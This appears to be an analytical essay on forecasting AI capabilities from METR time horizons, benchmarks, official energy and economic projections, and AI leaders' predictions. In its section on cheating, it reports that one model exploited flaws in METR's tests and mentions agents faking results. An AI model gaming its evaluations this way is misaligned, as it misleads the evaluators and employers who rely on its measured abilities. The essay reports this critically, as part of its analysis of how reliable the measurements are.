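As a last step, METR calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs at random, refitting the curve each time, and reporting the range that covers 95% of the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The true horizon could therefore be about half the estimate or more than twice it, and errors in the human completion times would add further uncertainty.

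### Adding a growth rate

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its future value is:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time in days)

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, it found a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but much faster growth in recent years. The table applies three of METR's doubling times to the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

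| Period that sets the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The slowest and fastest forecasts differ by a factor of almost five after one year and 22 after two. All three start from the same measurement, so they differ only in which past years the forecaster treats as typical.

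In January 2026, the long-run trend in METR's time-horizon measurements pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, raised the median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, and in March Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative. The forecast was a compromise between an old trend and a new one, and Todd found the same compromise in other forecasts from the previous year.

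METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026), gives results on a new, harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. A working week of 40 hours is close to Cotra's one-in-five figure and just above the middle row of the table. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, about three times what the seven-month trend implied.

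### Whether the speed-up is real

Some of the faster growth could be an artefact of measuring task difficulty by how long humans take. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from how often 26 AI systems solved them. Difficulty mostly rose in step with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so the trend since 2024 starts in the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

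The changes to the tasks also made growth look faster. In the January revision, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The revision also affects work that used the earlier figure, such as the OECD's four scenarios, which start from 137 minutes for GPT-5.

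These objections are weaker against the growth during 2026, from about five hours to about 40. That is three doublings in under a year, well above the range where extra minutes make little difference. METR also found a speed-up with a different measure when it studied Anthropic from the inside. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The remaining doubt is about the new tasks, because most of their human completion times are estimates.

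### Uncertain levels, steadier growth

METR's best guess is that correcting for errors in the human times would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounts for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out. This makes the tasks look harder and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

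The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The growth rate depends only on the ratios between models' horizons, and an error that inflates every horizon by the same factor does not change those ratios. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

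An error in the starting value has a limited effect on a forecast. Going from 40 hours to 160, about a working month, takes two doublings, or just over seven months at the latest rate. In ErnestScribbler's least favourable case, the starting value is wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by a little over four months in either direction. Using the 196-day trend instead of the latest rate adds almost six months to the same forecast, and this error grows for more distant targets.

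### Full marks and cheating

A saturated benchmark no longer measures progress. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the technology site QbitAI. Any later model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is at mathematics. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress had almost stopped, although AI solved two Millennium problems that same autumn.

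METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the set and only a few long tasks could show where it would fail. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Harder tasks would solve this problem, but paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each one is slow and expensive. In its January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

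Cheating can distort a result even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests so often that its time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs. Metavert gives about 11 hours if they count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest is still the most useful for a forecaster who wants to know what the model can reliably do, because an employer still needs the work done if a software agent fakes the result.

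### Abilities that tests miss or exaggerate

A score depends on the instructions, tools and computing budget the tester gives the model, so a better set-up may bring out more ability. METR compared two set-ups when it changed the software that connects models to its tasks. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, and OpenAI's o3 also did significantly better with the old. METR found no significant difference for the other three models. But both set-ups were general-purpose, and a specialised one can make more difference, as it did in the forecasting competitions. It is therefore safer to treat a published score as the least a model can do.

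Leaked questions cause the opposite error. If a model's training data included a question and its answer, the model can recall the answer without being able to solve similar problems, and its score will be too high. Testers try to prevent this by keeping questions private, and METR requires the companies that host some models for it not to store any data from its private tasks. For a forecaster, the best protection is a result that nobody could have leaked, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody had one for Claude to memorise.

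Public tests also omit the strongest systems. METR's regular chart covers only models the public can use, while OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal one. Testers who have access inside a company may not be free to publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

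Results also take time to appear. A time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and some models never get one. "You shouldn't treat our reporting as a complete record of the most capable models," METR warns. After adding Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR published no new horizon it considered robust until November. If the true horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it more than tripled in between. Governments can be slower still. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then languished inside the government.

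Forecasters can correct for delay by using the model's release date as the date of each measurement and extending the trend from there. Unreleased models are harder to account for. A forecast of what exists anywhere needs a higher starting value to include them, and outsiders can only guess how much higher. A forecast of what the public can use doesn't need this correction.

### Benchmark tasks and paid work

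METR gives reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could do an eight-hour working day. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The human completion times also come from people new to the task, who need longer than an employee who already knows the project.

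In its November study, METR added some tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design AI tests that METR could use. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a trend.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a much larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that models handle with 80% success in real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated figures were 33 times too high for OpenAI (about nine hours, compared with 16 minutes in real work) and 41 times too high for Google. Part of the gap may come from the method of comparison, because Naam inferred the METR figures from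 the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, and staff may give AI the jobs they find hardest to specify. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures paid work more directly. It is the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. GPT-6 Astra, which completes week-long software tasks about half the time, scored about 21%.

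Naam argues that AI's performance in real work is also improving more slowly than METR's trend suggests. The index gives reason to doubt this, since the share of acceptable projects grew more than sixteenfold in 13 months. That share is still below half, so a client who gave Fable 5.2 one of these projects would more often than not get work worse than a professional's.

Another sixteenfold rise would take the score far above 100%, so forecasters often use the odds instead, p / (1 − p), where p is the score. Odds have no upper limit. The index's odds rose from 0.026 to 0.70, about 27-fold. Another 27-fold rise over the next 13 months would bring the score to about 95% by December 2027.

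The result of this method depends heavily on the starting point. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 2% at the benchmark's launch in November 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in the odds gives a little under 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3 in December 2024, and starting from that score gives only a little over 50%. The forecast for the Remote Labor Index also rests on just two points, too few to tell whether growth is slowing. One of them, the 41.3%, comes from the company that sells the model. Freelance clients are also harder to satisfy than a computer that checks answers to mathematics problems. The 95% forecast for the end of 2027 is therefore better treated as the optimistic end of a range than as its middle.

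## Official energy, labour and economic projections

Official bodies publish hardly any dated forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but they do project how much electricity data centres will use and how fast output and employment will grow. Forecasters can therefore consult them on AI's energy needs and possible economic effects. These bodies have also made similar projections in other fields for decades, so forecasters can check which kinds have been reliable.

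### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projected in the 2010 edition of its annual World Energy Outlook that the world would have 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2024. According to a study described in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the world reached that total in January 2015, about nine years early.

Later editions repeated the error in a form that the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made famous with a graph. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, but then projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level. The main scenario of the 2018 edition even projected a fall to 90 GW a year by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) noted. GreentechLead's *Global Energy Demand Growth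 Slows in 2025 as Solar PV Leads Surge* reports that 800 GW of renewable capacity was added in 2025, about three-quarters of it solar. That is roughly 600 GW of solar, more than six times the level projected for 2035.

If yearly installations are projected to stay flat, the total still grows, but by the same amount each year instead of compounding. If installations actually grow by 30% a year, the projection for yearly installations is too low by a factor of 1.3 after one year, 3.7 after five and almost 14 after ten. Updating the starting point every year keeps the one-year error modest but doesn't reduce the ten-year error.

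The IEA's forecasts have not always been too low, however. In October 2025 it cut its forecast of renewables growth for 2025–30 by 5%, mainly because it expected less solar (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). The 2025 Outlook again projects roughly flat solar installations, averaging 540 to 650 GW a year up to 2035 depending on the scenario (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). This was right for one year at least. Gabriel Lopez and two colleagues at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, put installations at 593 GW in 2024 and almost the same in 2025, so a forecaster who routinely added a third to the IEA's solar figures would have overshot.

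### Accurate totals, inaccurate parts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, scores the past projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. For each year, it averages the percentage errors of all earlier editions' projections, ignoring whether they were too high or too low. If the true value was 10 and three editions had projected 11, 12 and 13, the average error is 20%. The table gives some results from the *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which covers editions back to 1994, or to 2007 for individual sources of electricity.

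| Quantity (US) | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Price of imported crude oil | 45.6% | 32.8% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 97.8% |

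The EIA was off by about 7% on how much electricity Americans would buy, but by 20% to 49% on how much of it would come from gas, wind, solar and coal. Total energy use changes slowly because people keep cars, appliances and industrial machines for many years, but the mix of sources can change much faster. Because the projected sources had to add up to the projected demand, underestimating gas, wind and solar meant overestimating coal, so the errors largely cancelled in the total.

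Lopez and co-authors found a similar pattern in the IEA's Outlooks from 1993 to 2022, where projections of total energy demand were largely accurate and projections of solar power were far too low. They advocate a fully renewable energy system and think the IEA holds it back, so unlike the EIA when it evaluated its own projections, they have a reason to stress the failures they find.

Percentages can exaggerate errors in small quantities. The 46% error for solar averaged 38 billion kilowatt-hours, while the 49% error for coal averaged 513 billion. The most extreme case was net petroleum imports, where the average error was 488%, largely because the true value passed through zero when the United States became a net exporter. An agency concerned with the whole energy system can reasonably treat a large percentage error in solar as minor, but a solar investor cannot. Someone forecasting AI is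 usually in the investor's position, because they are interested in a small part of the economy that may become a large one.

### Projections that are not predictions

The EIA's standard answer to this criticism is that its projections show what would happen under stated assumptions, including that current laws stay the same. Its main projection therefore has tax credits for wind and solar expiring on schedule, although Congress has extended them several times. The IEA's standard answer is similar. Its *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) says, "None of the scenarios in the WEO are a forecast."

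The IEA's scenarios differ mostly in what they assume about government policy. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in force, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds firmly developed plans (Evans, 2026, in *IEA*). A third scenario works backwards from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100.

The answer is partly right, because a projection that assumes the law will not change isn't refuted when the law changes. But policy changes can't explain all of the IEA's errors, because the agency also makes assumptions about technology. The IEA says its Current Policies Scenario assumes slow progress in overcoming technical barriers and so tends to show new technologies spreading more slowly than they recently have. *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (pv magazine USA, 2020) points out that the IEA described its model as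 "designed to replicate how energy markets function", which sounds much like forecasting.

The IEA also publishes shorter-term outlooks that it does call forecasts, and these were too low as well. In 2021, it forecast nearly 40% more new renewable capacity for that year than it had a year earlier, partly because the pandemic did less damage than it had expected (Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021)). Between 2020 and 2022, it raised its renewables forecast by 76%, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*.

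A forecaster can still use conditional projections by weighting each one by the probability of its condition. Suppose an agency's main projection is 50 units of solar power if a tax credit lapses, and its alternative projection is 100 if Congress renews the credit. Someone who thinks renewal is 80% likely should expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 units. Using the main projection of 50 as a forecast assumes that renewal is impossible.

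Forecasters can also infer little from an unchanged scenario. Evans reports that the main scenarios in the November 2026 Outlook changed little from the year before, although the IEA calls the Hormuz crisis of 2026 the largest energy shock in history. The agency explored the possible response to the crisis in a separate case.

### Expert judgement against cost trends

If an agency's model is too cautious, alternatives include asking specialists and extending the historical trend. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Jing Meng and colleagues, PNAS, 2021) compares these two methods for energy technologies. It checks experts' past forecasts against costs in 2019, and does the same for forecasts from simple statistical models that used only the data available at the time.

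The models rest on two regularities. In the first, usually called Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. In the second, Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles:

cost = starting cost × (total production / starting production)^(−b)

If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, b is 0.32, and a tenfold increase in production cuts the cost by just over half. Forecasters can use either rule without predicting which invention will come next.

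Overall, the models did better than the experts, but both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and markets.

This is a reason for AI forecasters to start with the trend and then ask experts why it might change, rather than start with the experts. The support is weaker than it looks because cost records for energy technologies often go back decades, while METR's time horizons go back only to 2019. The choice of which years to extend changed the one-year forecast almost fivefold.

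### Output and jobs

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for the US Congress, regularly reviews its two-year and five-year forecasts. Its errors have been similar in size to those of the White House and private forecasters, and all three have tended to err at the same times. The CBO attributes many of its larger errors to recessions, swings in oil prices and changes in the trend of productivity. In the late 1990s, for example, forecasters were slow to recognise that computers and other investment had raised productivity growth. If AI has a large economic effect, it will probably come through another change in the productivity trend, and forecasts have been least accurate around such changes.

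Growth forecasts are also less precise than they seem. The EIA buys its GDP projections from an outside firm, and they missed the average growth rate by 0.8 percentage points on average. When the economy grows by about 2.5% a year, an error of that size is about a third of the growth. Many estimates of what AI will add to annual growth are smaller than this error, so a forecaster could be right about AI and still be wrong about GDP, or the reverse.

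The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects US employment ten years ahead, in total and by occupation, and later checks how accurate the projections were. In 2007 it expected employment to rise from about 151 million in 2006 to 166 million in 2016. The financial crisis followed, and employment in 2016 was about 156 million. The projected level was about 6% too high, but the projected increase was nearly three times the real one. Projections for single occupations tend to be less accurate than those for total employment, much as projections for single sources of electricity tend to be less accurate than those for total electricity.

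The BLS now takes AI into account occupation by occupation, and generally assumes that new technology changes employment gradually. It projects that the number of software developers will grow by about 18% from 2023 to 2033, compared with 4% for all jobs, because it expects demand for software to outweigh the labour that AI saves. It projects a decline of about 4% for insurance claims adjusters. These projections date from when the best AI models could manage software tasks that take people minutes, not a working week. More capable AI could reduce the need for developers, or make software so cheap that demand for it rises sharply, so the right adjustment is to widen the range around 18% rather than lower the number.

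### Electricity for data centres

The IEA published its first full report on AI and energy in April 2025. Data centres then used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and their consumption had grown by 12% a year for five years (The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025)). The report projected that data centres would use more than 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 and that consumption by AI-focused centres would more than quadruple by then. One of its main inputs was expected near-term shipments of AI servers, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*.

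A year later, the IEA's projection for 2030 had hardly changed. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data-centre consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. Growth in 2025 was 17%, in line with the earlier projection. Consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple from that level by 2030. Together these imply a 4.5-fold increase from 2024 (1.5 × 3), which is practically the same path as "more than quadrupling".

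One correct year is a good start, but the solar record suggests looking at the growth rate that comes next.

| Consumption | Growth in 2025 | Growth a year implied to 2030 | 2030 level as projected | 2030 level if 2025's growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 17% | 14% | 950 TWh | About 1,060 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres | 50% | 25% | 3 times 2025 | 7.6 times 2025 |

The two methods differ by only about 12% for all data centres. For AI-focused data centres, the projection is lower by a factor of 2.5 because it immediately halves the growth rate.

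The IEA gives specific physical reasons for this slowdown, so the projection is better grounded than the old solar projections, which rested on habit. It cites a shortage of memory for AI chips, which it expects to last at least until the end of 2027, and delays in connecting data centres to the grid. It considers very fast growth before 2030 less likely than it did in 2025, but sees more room for growth afterwards.

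The spending figures are harder to reconcile. Five technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA reports that they were expected to spend 75% more in 2026, which would be at least $700 billion. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a summary of the November 2026 Outlook by the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives $565 billion for all data-centre investment in 2025 and about $4 trillion in total by 2030. If the $4 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $800 billion a year, not far above what the five companies alone were expected to spend in 2026. Not all of their spending goes on data centres, but the projection seems to leave little room for further growth.

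The same Outlook describes fewer than 100 large AI projects that together would need 50 GW, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. At full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, almost as much as the increase the IEA projects between 2025 and 2030. Developers won't complete every project, and data centres seldom run at full power. Still, the IEA has begun to monitor 93 such sites by satellite and found that capacity had grown tenfold in two years. Its earlier update had reported a tripling in 18 months. If the two figures cover comparable sites, the doubling time fell from about 11 months to about seven.

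In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has estimated data-centre electricity use for two decades, and its projections have erred in both directions. Its researchers contributed to a 2007 government report which warned that consumption could nearly double in five years, from 61 TWh in 2006 to more than 100 TWh in 2011. Consumption instead levelled off as operators moved work to larger, more efficient centres. The laboratory's 2016 report estimated consumption at about 70 TWh for 2014 and projected about 73 TWh for 2020. AI servers then arrived, and the laboratory's December 2024 report estimated 176 TWh for 2023 and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028.

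Both projections roughly continued the recent trend, but growth stopped after the first and accelerated after the second. A forecaster could not have predicted either change from the consumption data alone. The laboratory's latest range, 13% to 27% growth a year, is honest about this uncertainty and more useful than a single central estimate.

Even a perfect electricity forecast would be a poor guide to AI progress. According to the IEA, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the main AI providers reported three times as many users and five times as much revenue. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, though newer uses such as video and software agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

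The data-centre boom does not yet show up strongly in national electricity totals. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecast US electricity use to rise by close to 2% in 2026, with air conditioning and industry contributing as well as data centres.

### What economists expect from AI

Most official growth projections do not separate out the effect of AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people directly about that effect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public took part. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European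 than those who did not, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers.

Participants forecast yearly US GDP growth twice, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
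| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups expected growth to stay close to its average of 2.4% over the previous five years. Their forecasts were still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for comparison. Those eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%.

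On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, though only 14% to rapid progress. But they expected the economic effects to be slow. The reason they cited most often was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The economists' forecasts for the labour market differ more from the official ones. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050. The CBO projects an average of 62.4% for 2025–29 and 62.1% for the late 2040s. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect the share to fall to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues compare this with the slow-progress scenario and attribute about 4 points of the decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The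 10 million is a rough figure because the two scenarios would differ in other ways too.

The CBO is also more cautious about productivity. It projects that total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, will be 0.82% a year in 2025–29, while the economists expect 1.2%. The recent rate was 0.97%.

Researchers who try to isolate AI's contribution disagree much more. Karger and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, which compounds to between 4% and 14% over ten years. In a projection made with the Wharton budget model, AI raises productivity and GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035. The GDP forecasts agree closely because AI is still a small part of each, so their agreement is not evidence of a consensus about AI.

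Karger and colleagues also found that people in the survey disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect very capable AI to affect growth and jobs differently, rather than because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. Evidence that AI is ahead of schedule would therefore resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement.

By late 2026, AI was ahead of schedule, at least in software. Even in the survey's slow scenario for 2030, AI completes half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work, but the best models were already completing tasks that take a person a week about half the time. Yet GDP and total employment still showed no large effect.

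There are hints of change among young workers that the totals don't show. One study that Karger and colleagues review found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but not specifically at firms that had adopted AI, so something other than AI may be responsible.

### When to move away from the official figure

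For GDP, total employment and total electricity use over the next few years, the official figure is a strong starting point, and a forecaster who departs from it by much needs an unusually good reason. These totals are slow to change because most of what makes them up has nothing to do with AI. The survey gives a way to judge how large a departure could be. If economists expect 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, to which they give a 14% chance, they must expect about 2.4% otherwise. For someone who gives rapid progress a probability p, the corresponding forecast is:

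expected growth = 3.3p + 2.4(1 − p)

Raising p from 14% to 50% lifts the forecast only from 2.5% to about 2.85%. The formula is approximate because the survey reports medians. A forecaster who wants a much higher figure has to disagree with the economists about what rapid progress would do to growth, as some AI experts in the survey did, and should defend that disagreement separately. Pooling the economists' individual uncertainties gives a wide 80% range for growth in 2025–29 under rapid progress, from 1.2% to 6.4%.

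For quantities that grow by a large percentage every year, such as the capacity of AI data centres, an agency's latest measurement is valuable, but its long-range projection is a weak guide. A forecaster can start from the measurement, apply the recent growth rate, and then look for a physical or financial limit that would slow growth, and for when it would do so. The IEA's memory shortage, expected to last through 2027, is one such limit. The record of the solar projections shows that rapid growth can last a long time, so the claim that it can't continue is not enough on its own to justify forecasting a slowdown.

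## Forecasts by AI company leaders and scenario authors

The boldest predictions of what AI will be able to do, and when, come from AI company leaders and writers of detailed scenarios. Company leaders see new systems months before the public does, though they also gain the most from being believed. Scenario writers have less access, but each scenario contains many dated numbers that anyone can check as time passes.

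### What the leaders predicted

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was less sure about twelve months out, when he said "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. He still expected programmers to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

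The six months in Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, marked it "false in the relevant sense". Readers disagreed about which sense was relevant, because Amodei had not said whose code he meant or how to count it. Lines of code are the natural measure, but a simple script can produce any number of unneeded lines. One reader linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even for lines of code at Anthropic. A compilation by Keenable lists later estimates of around 25–30% for major companies. The forecast was therefore far off for code in general, but it was probably off by months rather than years for Anthropic's own code, since by early 2026 Amodei was reporting that some of the company's engineers no longer wrote any code themselves.

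In early 2025 he gave several versions of his forecast of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as forecasting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. But Windows Central quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal at Davos, "I don't know if it'll be 2027," though he doubted it would take much longer. In March he said two to four years, with 70 or 80 percent confidence. The first version sounds like a firm deadline of 2027, but the March version allows for 2029 and for a roughly one-in-four chance that he is wrong.

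Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. These systems would match Nobel laureates in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person doing digital work, and work alone on tasks for hours, days or even weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this forecast testable and argues that it is unlikely to come true. The deadline has not passed, and the proofs AI produced in 2026 are work of the highest rank. But the best model still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the part of the forecast about digital work looks very unlikely to come true in time.

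Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worded his forecast more cautiously, writing in *Reflections* (January 2025) that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. Programming agents caught on in 2025, but agents for everyday computer tasks struggled to find users. Strictly, the word "may" makes the forecast impossible to refute, and if it meant a 40% chance, for example, a miss was the more likely outcome.

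Elon Musk, who runs xAI, hedged less. In 2024 he predicted that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The Ledger also marks this as missed, and jessicata calls it mostly false, though hard to grade because AI's abilities are so uneven. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, meaning AI "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year, and otherwise "next year for sure", which pushed his date back a year. Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and superintelligence has not come.

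Eric Schmidt made the best forecast in this group and one of the worst. In July 2025, he said on the podcast Moonshots that AI "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge "in the next one year", and world-class programmers within one or two. *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), a summary of the interview, gives one to two years for both and attributes the view to a "San Francisco consensus", so Schmidt was partly passing on what people in the industry expected. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 14 months after the interview. In April 2025, Schmidt had predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, but it did not.

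Company forecasts can also underestimate the pace of progress. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but its system solved a Millennium problem in September 2026.

### Six months that become six to 18

Todd's October 2026 article compares how well several groups forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He says he underestimated it too. The outcomes fell within his stated ranges for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were far too low. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who expected too much, and "only a little". Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

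That rule multiplies the leaders' stated time by between one and three. The table applies the upper end to five of the claims above.

| Claim | Made | Deadline | Result at the deadline | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed | September 2026 |
| Agents change companies' output (Altman) | January 2025 | December 2025 | Missed | December 2027 |
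| AI smarter than any single human (Musk) | 2024 | December 2025 | Missed | End of 2027 or later |
| AI replaces most programmers (Schmidt) | April 2025 | April 2026 | Missed | April 2028 |
| World-class AI mathematicians (Schmidt) | July 2025 | July 2026 | About two months late | July 2028 |

Under strict deadlines, all five claims failed, although a lenient judge could pass the last one, about mathematics, because nobody defined "world-class" and OpenAI's system may have been good enough before OpenAI published the proof. Under Todd's rule, the mathematics claim succeeds, and the result for the code claim depends on whose code one counts. It is too early to judge the other three by this rule, because a one-year forecast from 2025 cannot fail under it before late 2027. The finding that leaders were only a little too optimistic is therefore based mainly on capabilities that AI already has.

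Averaging only the claims that came true makes the typical delay look too short, because it leaves out the slowest ones. Schmidt's 12-month forecast for mathematics took 14 months to come true, a factor of 1.2. His 12-month forecast for programmers had still not come true after 20 months, in December 2026, a factor of at least 1.6 that is still growing.

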